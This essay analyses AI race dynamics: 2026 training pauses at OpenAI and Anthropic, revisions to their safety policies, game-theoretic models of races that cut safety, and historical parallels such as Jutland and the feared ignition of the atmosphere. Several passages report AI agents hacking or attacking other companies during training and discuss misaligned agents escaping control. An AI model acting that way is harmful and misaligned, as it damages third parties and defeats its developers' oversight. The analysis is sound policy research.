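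Nobody has an authoritative figure for the American lead. Dario Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He runs Anthropic, so his estimate is informed but hardly independent. Brundage and Werner wrote only, in *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones "some number of months later" and that the gap had narrowed. Alexander's estimate of one to two years is based on counting chips. Chinese developers may be closer than their chips suggest because, as he says, they quickly pick up or steal most American advances.

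| Delay | Length | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, part of its reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run, from November | at least 6 weeks | 23% | 12% |

By Amodei's estimate, none of these delays would have given China the lead. OpenAI's two stoppages total 25 days, about a seventh of a six-month lead. Amodei calls his own company's six-week delay "very substantial", which is fair if its nearest American competitor is only a few months away.

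The table probably overstates how much a pause hurts the country. When OpenAI pauses, the American lead shrinks only if no other American company takes its place at the front, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A pause by one company mostly hurts that company, which loses money and standing. Staff can also do other work in the meantime, so a two-week pause in one kind of training need not delay the next model by two weeks. If Chinese developers get many of their advances from American ones, a slowdown by the American leader also gives them less to copy.

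Other omissions could lead us to underestimate the effect of the delays. If AI systems are speeding up research, a week lost near the end of the race could matter more than a week lost now. The lead is also uncertain, because outsiders estimate it by comparing released models. That comparison leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra and any model that a Chinese company hasn't released.

Several of these delays were also partly caused by earlier haste. OpenAI had not monitored all of its training runs that used tools, and it extended the monitoring only after its agents had hacked another company. A developer that had built stronger barriers beforehand might have lost less time overall. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, one serious accident could cause a much longer delay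 than any of these pauses.

The most important missing number is how much the delays improved safety. OpenAI described what it repaired during its two weeks but did not estimate how much the repairs reduced the chance of catastrophe. The delays look short compared with the lead, but without that estimate nobody can say whether they were worthwhile or whether delays twice as long would have been better.

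### Rules that would stop a line of work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires it to halt further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The length of such a halt depends on how quickly the developer solves the problem. It could last a day and leave the developer's lead intact, or last long enough to use up the whole lead.

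The rule soon came into use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new, stricter requirements, while many other workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The halt had become partial because OpenAI decided it knew which safeguards were needed. It might not have been able to decide that so quickly if the problem had been a model with dangerous goals.

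Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement rather than permanently ban AI that helps build AI. He says it would be dangerous for any company to attempt a version with no human involvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei proposes that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

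Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half, longer than the whole lead over China on Amodei's estimate.

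The actual delay would be shorter, since staff and older models could keep working during each wait. The more the new model would have sped up work on its successor, the longer the delay, but also the more reason there is to study the model first.

Another objection, from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, is that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator behaving well, and that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. That is a reason to design the agency carefully, but it has little to do with China. On China, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on this, though he criticises much of the rest of Amodei's case.

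### Saving the lead for the most dangerous stage

The best argument for racing is that safety takes time and a lead can provide it. Aschenbrenner makes this argument when he discusses a six-month pause. On this view, a careful developer should move quickly while the systems are fairly harmless and slow down when they become dangerous.

A month of safety work is probably more useful late in AI development than early. Researchers can't test a dangerous model before it exists, and by then they may have better AI systems to help them. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work. If models can also do alignment research, a month then could produce far more of it than a month today.

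Saving time is still a gamble. Suppose a month of safety work now would remove n percentage points of risk and a month at the dangerous stage would remove m. Let q be the chance that the month saved now is still available later and that the developer then uses it for safety. As far as safety is concerned, saving the month pays only if

q × m > n

If a month of safety work is worth four times as much late in development as early on, saving an early month for later improves safety only if q, the chance that the month is eventually spent on safety work, is above one in four. If there is an even chance that a rival will have caught up by then, and an even chance that the developer will use any remaining lead to go further ahead, q is exactly one in four and the saving gains nothing. This calculation leaves out that hurrying may make the developer more likely to win and may also cause accidents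 along the way.

The early month may also be more valuable than the argument assumes. Amodei says current models can teach us an almost endless amount about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for companies to slow down now.

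He would like an extra year or two and insists that China must not overtake in the meantime, but he puts the lead at six to twelve months at best, so the lead alone would not provide the time he wants. The rest would have to come from slowing China down, through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, or from an agreement under which both sides slow down. Brundage and Werner doubt that export controls can do more than delay China's development of very powerful AI, although a delay of a year might be enough for this purpose.

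A developer also has to know that it is ahead. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a version of this plan. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. American companies are only a few months apart, so clear evidence of such a lead may never exist.

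The promise also lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It could spend months trying to make a powerful model safe, see a competitor draw close, and then be free to go ahead even though the model still wasn't safe. Both companies would then be at the most dangerous stage with no time to spare. A lead has to be long enough to finish the safety work, because half-finished work may have little benefit.

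Even a company with a long lead might prefer to keep it rather than use it for safety work. The lead could bring in revenue or make the next stage harder for competitors to reach, and the company could always point to a competitor behind it to justify another month of racing. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that Anthropic's presence at the front encourages others to race, and that it could set an example of good practice from second place.

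The delays of 2026 are the best evidence that companies will give up part of a lead, even a short one. But those delays lasted only weeks and mostly came after something had gone wrong. The plan requires companies to delay for months, at a stage when the technology would be worth far more to them than it is now.

### Competition in the companies' own rules

Companies have also made allowances for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars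 in damage. Finally, it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second model's refusal may do little good. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second badly aligned model could also escape, whatever the first one does.

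Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The obvious worry is that staying slightly safer than the least careful developer is a low standard, and it gets lower whenever that developer takes less care. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The clause does allow the company to tighten its requirements, and it did so in 2026.

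Anthropic's change went further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It now lists what it plans to do whatever others do, and separately recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

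Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

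The argument is strong against a pause long enough to put Anthropic out of contention but weak against a pause of a few weeks, since Anthropic paused in the summer and again in November without falling out of the race. A pledge with a time limit, such as a promise to stop for up to two months whenever a safeguard was missing, would have met much of the company's objection.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He appreciated the honesty, since admitting that a promise no longer holds is better than quietly breaking it. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases its policy doesn't cover, but outsiders can no longer point to a hard commitment and say that Anthropic has broken it. Amodei argues that good practices spread because other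 companies copy them to attract staff and customers. Weaker promises might spread in the same way.

The White House tried to set a common standard in September 2026. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

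Auditors and committees cost money and take some staff time. They could make it easier for an American company to be careful by reassuring it that its domestic competitors are taking the same precautions. But they don't require anyone to delay a model, and a company that believed it was losing could leave the agreement without a penalty. Two months after signing, Amodei was asking Congress for a legally binding speed limit.

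## How competition pushes safety down

A developer can work out how much risk it would accept if its rival's plans were fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Each may then cut safety because it expects the other to. Economists and political scientists have modelled this process, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no participant could do better by changing only its own. Researchers can use these models to study which features of a race lead careful developers to take more risk, and how much one developer's caution would make the others more cautious. They can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to assume a level of danger to begin with.

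### Teams that trade safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper from Oxford by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so full precautions lower a team's score by one point. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

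As in the earlier calculation, a team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

The size of μ determines the trade-off between safety and speed. When μ is large, differences in ability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners, but a reckless team can easily beat a more talented one when it is small.

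Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, and since its own win is worth s on average and the rival's is worth s(1 − e), the team gains se each time. But it would have won 1/n of the races anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

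s × e / μ = 1 / n

That gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if the formula comes to more than 1.

When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Extra rivals raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has fewer safe wins to lose by cutting precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but with five teams it is still 60%.

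In these examples, recklessness makes the prize less valuable, so safety doesn't fall to zero. Once an AI has only an even chance of working, a team gains too little from winning to justify taking more risk. Both teams still end up worse off than if they had taken full precautions, with an expected payoff of 0.25 each instead of 0.5.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team becomes reckless, because the extra danger matters only if it wins, which it seldom does. A strong team has more to lose, but being very careful could let weaker teams overtake it by skimping on safety. With two teams and μ and e at 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the same level every team chose when none knew its own capability. The winner's capability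 averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third, and the risk of disaster rises to two-thirds.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second:

safety of the winner = lead / enmity

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which AI teams can move faster by skipping safety precautions. Two equally capable teams that know each other's capability undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. Disaster is then certain at any enmity above zero, where enmity is how much each team minds the other winning. A team with a lead can keep some precautions and still win. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams are a third of a point apart on average, and at an enmity of 1 the average risk of disaster is two-thirds.

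| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These risks are for μ = 1. When capability matters more, public knowledge can be much more dangerous than private knowledge. With μ at 5 and two bitter enemies, the risk is 5% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if each also knows the other's. Public knowledge is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong, while private knowledge is dangerous only when every team is weak. When knowledge is private, adding rivals can also lower the risk. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

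It doesn't follow that developers should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust rivals need to agree on anything.

Under the rule for public knowledge, a leader has time for full precautions if its lead is at least as long as the time those precautions take multiplied by enmity. With a six-month lead, it has time for precautions that take six months if enmity is 1, and twelve months if enmity is 0.5. It has more time at lower enmity because a rival that doesn't dread losing keeps some precautions of its own. By this rule, a country with a six-month lead would have had ample time for the delays of a few weeks in 2026, though a company with a competitor right behind it might not have.

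### How much a small advantage decides

A team with the highest score by a hair's breadth always wins in Armstrong's model, but research is seldom so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states, and if the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m k₁) / [exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)]

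The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the scores. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 55% when m is 2, 65% when m is 6, and over 99% when m is 60. Armstrong's model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

The risk of disaster falls sharply when luck matters more in the race. In the example with two bitter enemies, where neither knows its own or the other's capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a 50% risk when m is infinite, about 35% when m is 6, and zero when m is 2. At m = 2, cutting corners would gain so little that even states that think losing is as bad as a disaster take full precautions.

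Luck also changes the effect of information. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions sharply when they learn they are close. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from those cuts. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, above about m = 6 in their main example, so the earlier paper's warning against openness applies only to such races.

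A race may become more decisive as a technology becomes better understood. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on building a bomb. This example is weak evidence at best, because the war was spreading and hostility was growing in the same years.

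It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. If a model's quality depends largely on computing power, as Alexander assumed when he estimated the cost of testing, money buys capability fairly reliably and m is high. If progress depends on ideas that could occur to anyone, m is lower.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose the two sides' precautions count equally towards the overall risk. In the example with an infinite m, each side then halves its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. This happens because each side's caution still slows it down as much as before, but now controls only half of the risk.

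### Laggards that gamble

In these models, each side chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) follows two states through many rounds as each gradually learns about a technology. In any round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment can cause a disaster that ruins both states, such as an accidental nuclear war. A state that keeps learning for long enough can deploy the technology without any danger.

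The most reckless state is often the one slightly behind. A state that is far behind usually waits, because even a gamble would probably fail. A state that is close enough to have a real chance, and dreads losing, deploys the AI it has. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can achieve the same results with a version it understands better. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the pattern reverses when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. The laggard then waits until it has caught up, and the race becomes dangerous at that point.

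This complicates the case for widening a lead. Holding back a weak rival may persuade it to give up. But if the rival is hostile and capable, a wider lead may first make it more desperate, and the danger falls only when the lead is so wide that taking risks can't help it catch up. Stafford and colleagues think reducing the hostility may work better than helping a laggard catch up, and in their model less hostility never raises the risk.

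A leader facing a reckless laggard may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This is the most public-spirited form of the race argument, and it is sound within the model because a victory ends the game. In reality, the winner would also have to stop the loser from continuing its own dangerous project.

Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader does too, and states that are level use only the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, because both states would start using the version they had been afraid to deploy. A bigger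 reduction would still help. The problem arises only when states were holding back out of fear, which is less common at high enmity.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why companies might keep racing to build AGI even if they believed it would do them more harm than good. The firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, a larger part goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

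Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that two firms could race to build AGI. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of happening whoever wins, is worth −9 to both. AGI then has an expected value of −0.5 even for the firm that builds it. But a firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead can expect −1.35, so it does better to compete for an even chance of winning, which has an expected value of −0.925.

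In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) extends this reasoning with a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their timing, because it appears in the payoffs of both the leader and the follower and cancels out. In the example, competing is still better by 0.425 if a catastrophe is ten times as bad, at −90. Tan calls the cases where players deploy at a negative expected value the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because AGI has to be more valuable to be worth building, while the incentive to build it first stays the same.

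The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the risk is the same whether or not the player joins. It matters again if a second competitor makes the race more dangerous. With catastrophe at −9, joining is worthwhile until it raises the risk from 15% to 19.5%. At −90, joining stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 15.5%. A developer that believes the catastrophe would be that bad should therefore stay out if it expects its entry to add even one percentage point of risk.

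Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, but not with both waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that two tied firms that can watch each other and adjust their speed may both pause while their capabilities are not too far beyond what is safe.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the racers, because the winner would still take everything. Events in 2026 only partly support this prediction. After their models attacked other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for weeks, then resumed it.

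If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a firm that warns of catastrophe while building AGI may believe its own warning. It may sincerely want a law that slows every firm down, since that would relieve the pressure to keep up. Limits on computing power are less certain to help. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, some of those resources go into safety and the risk can fall. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk.

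### A scenario with numbers

Gan estimated how much racing speeds up AI development. His model covers the takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory, by which Gan mainly means losing control of a misaligned AI, destroys what all three have at stake.

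| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

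The common rule sets one research share for all the laboratories, at the level that is best for them jointly. The share is only 0.06% of each laboratory's computing power, but the amount of computing power it allows for research grows over time, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months, 0.06% of a laboratory's computing power is more than all it had at the start. However, investors might not keep paying for that growth while progress was very slow.

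Racing laboratories demand a larger gain in safety in return for waiting than they would if all three acted together. When the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%, a racing laboratory will accept another month's delay only if it raises that chance to about 27%, while the three acting together would accept it for a rise to 25.06%. Most of the difference arises because the laboratories are competing for the commercial prize, and a smaller part because each ignores the harm it could do to the other two. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%.

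These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that laboratories are racing this hard. Its contribution is the comparison with a common rule, which depends heavily on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

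### When one laboratory holds back

Gan also asks what happens if only one of the three laboratories adopts the 0.06% research share. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. By Gan's formula, the laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred. If it cut its research share only to 10%, its rivals would cut theirs only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 68%.

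Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, arguing that a company acting alone would achieve little. Gan's scenario supports the claim that common rules work much better than one company's restraint. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that unilateral restraint is pointless, because lowering the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous benefit to everyone else.

Armstrong's model gives a more hopeful answer when one team can commit first, a case the paper leaves out because its teams choose at the same moment. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If one publicly binds itself to full precautions, the other's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, since it no longer has to keep pace with a reckless opponent. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The team that bound itself is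 also better off. It wins only a third of the time, but its victories are safe, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival has become more careful, the team would gain by cutting its own precautions.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. According to UChicago Harris, this can leave all the firms better off.

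The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether the losers can still cause harm. In Armstrong's model, a careful team that wins ends the danger, so the losers' recklessness does no harm. In Gan's, two laboratories that keep racing can still cause a catastrophe whatever the third does. Restraint by one laboratory is therefore most useful if its victory would stop the others and if it can be careful without slowing almost to a halt and giving up a fair chance of winning.

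Gan applied the same model to the White House Accord, which asks companies for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, at the maximum 75% research share, and the chance would fall further if they didn't. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work. He also fixes safety spending in advance, so his results don't cover a company that starts to care more about safety for its own sake.

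### Which results need a winner-takes-all prize

In all of these models, a developer gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, so developers choosing separately take more risk than they would choose together. This can happen without a single winner. In Gan's scenario, the laboratories compete for half of the total value, and they race even though a laboratory a full year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of the prize. Even with no prize for speed, they would accept a 12% risk, twice the 6% under the common rule.

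The more extreme results depend on the prize. Tan assumes that the second to reach AGI gets roughly nothing, and finds that sharing enough of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. His other remedy is to make developers liable for the harm they cause, but the liability would have to equal the loss to both players, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Two equal teams are certain to cause a disaster only if the highest score always wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard gambles only if it minds losing enough to accept the danger. It doesn't have to mind losing as much if the attempt is safer or more likely to succeed.

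Sharing the prize also greatly reduces the risk of disaster in Armstrong's model. Suppose two bitter enemies agree beforehand that the loser will get a third of the prize. Losing is then worth half as much as winning, which lowers enmity from 1 to 0.5. If nobody knows the teams' capabilities, the risk falls from 50% to zero. If everyone knows them, it falls from 67% to 42%.

But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break such a promise, and its rival knows this. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to offer a share of the benefits once it was sure of winning, but an offer made that late comes too late to make anyone more careful. Gan instead proposes that every laboratory publish its findings on capability immediately, so that none can get ahead. In his model, this slows them to the pace of the common rule, but he leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the findings.

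The argument for racing depends on the prize being large and lasting. But such a prize also gives the rival the strongest reason to cut its own precautions, and in these models it leads to the most dangerous races. If the loser can catch up within months, taking risks to win is harder to justify, and both sides are under less pressure to take them.

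## What weapons races did to safety

In formal models of races, rivals who fear losing take fewer precautions. Armies, navies and weapons laboratories have raced often enough for us to check this. We can convincingly blame a race for an accident only if someone knew of the danger and rejected a safer option to gain time. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls it intuitive that nuclear arms racing makes accidental detonations more likely, but adds that they are not inevitable.

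### Ammunition at Jutland

British battlecruisers of the First World War are a clear case. They carried battleship guns but were faster than battleships and had thinner armour. Their crews hoisted bags of cordite, a propellant, from magazines deep in the ship to the gun turrets. Doors and hatches along the way could keep a turret fire out of the magazine, but only if the crews kept them shut.

Officers in Vice-Admiral David Beatty's Battle Cruiser Fleet believed the side that fired faster would win. To keep the guns supplied, crews left magazine doors open and stacked charges outside them. At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up under German fire. About 3,300 of their crew died and about 30 survived.

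The Royal Navy knew that cordite fires could spread. In December 1914, flames shot down an ammunition hoist in the cruiser Kent, and a sergeant saved the ship by throwing a charge clear and flooding the compartment. The Admiralty does not seem to have authorised crews to leave magazine doors open. The practice developed on the ships, among officers who wanted to fire faster.

They may not have needed to take the risk. Alexander Grant, chief gunner of Beatty's flagship, Lion, had found the same habits on board and stopped them. He later said the guns still got their charges fast enough. At Jutland a shell wrecked one of Lion's turrets, and the charges there later caught fire. The ship survived because the magazine doors were shut and a dying officer, Major Francis Harvey, had ordered the magazine flooded.

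Rapid fire did not bring the advantage Beatty's officers expected. In the opening phase his battlecruisers scored about a dozen hits and took about forty, partly because of poor light and poor rangefinding. Open doors contributed to the explosions, as did British cordite, which was more prone to explode than German propellant. But Lion is good evidence that closed doors could save a ship.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

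People who write about AI more often cite the fear that the first atomic bomb would set the air on fire. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, told the story in a 1991 interview, published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the neighbouring air enough for the reaction to spread. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely" and thought that he had quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation.

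Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts Oppenheimer's visit to Compton in July 1943. Bethe's date fits better with his own memory of a discussion at Berkeley, before Los Alamos opened. Jason Matheny, then the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave a more alarming version. According to CSET, Enrico Fermi by one account put the danger as high as 10%, and nobody did the calculations until after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Bethe is the better witness because he was there and did one of the calculations, though he was speaking almost half a century later.

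The confusion probably comes from the best-known document on the subject, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller called LA-602. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats it as the study that came before the test and cites its closing call for further work as a sign that those in charge did not know the test was safe. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, which would be better evidence of what people knew before the test.

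LA-602 compares two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost by the hot air / energy gained from fusion

The fire dies out if the factor stays above 1. In air this hot, electrons break free of their atoms and give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes. Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy.

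Even so, the factor never fell below 1.6. A LessWrong post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, explains why the real margin was much wider. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. To reach the dangerous temperature, a bomb would have had to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees, and the Trinity bomb fell short of that by a factor of about 100 million. Physicists have since found that nitrogen fuses at most half as readily as the report assumed, which alone doubles the lowest factor to 3.2.

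A safety factor of 1.6 would have been uncomfortably small on its own. In 1954, designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. An error that large, a factor of 2.5, could have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6, but not the one of 100 million.

The evidence that Compton set a limit on the risk is much weaker. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Nautilus questions how much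 of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, that Compton had never seen the calculations, and that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable.

If Compton did set that limit, he was far more cautious than today's supporters of racing. If stopping had meant certain defeat by Germany, choosing defeat over any risk above three in a million would have implied a score, L, of 0.999997 for the rival's victory. Buck quotes him as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But in a world of 2.3 billion people, even a risk at this limit would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The physicists apparently never put the question to civilian officials in Washington.

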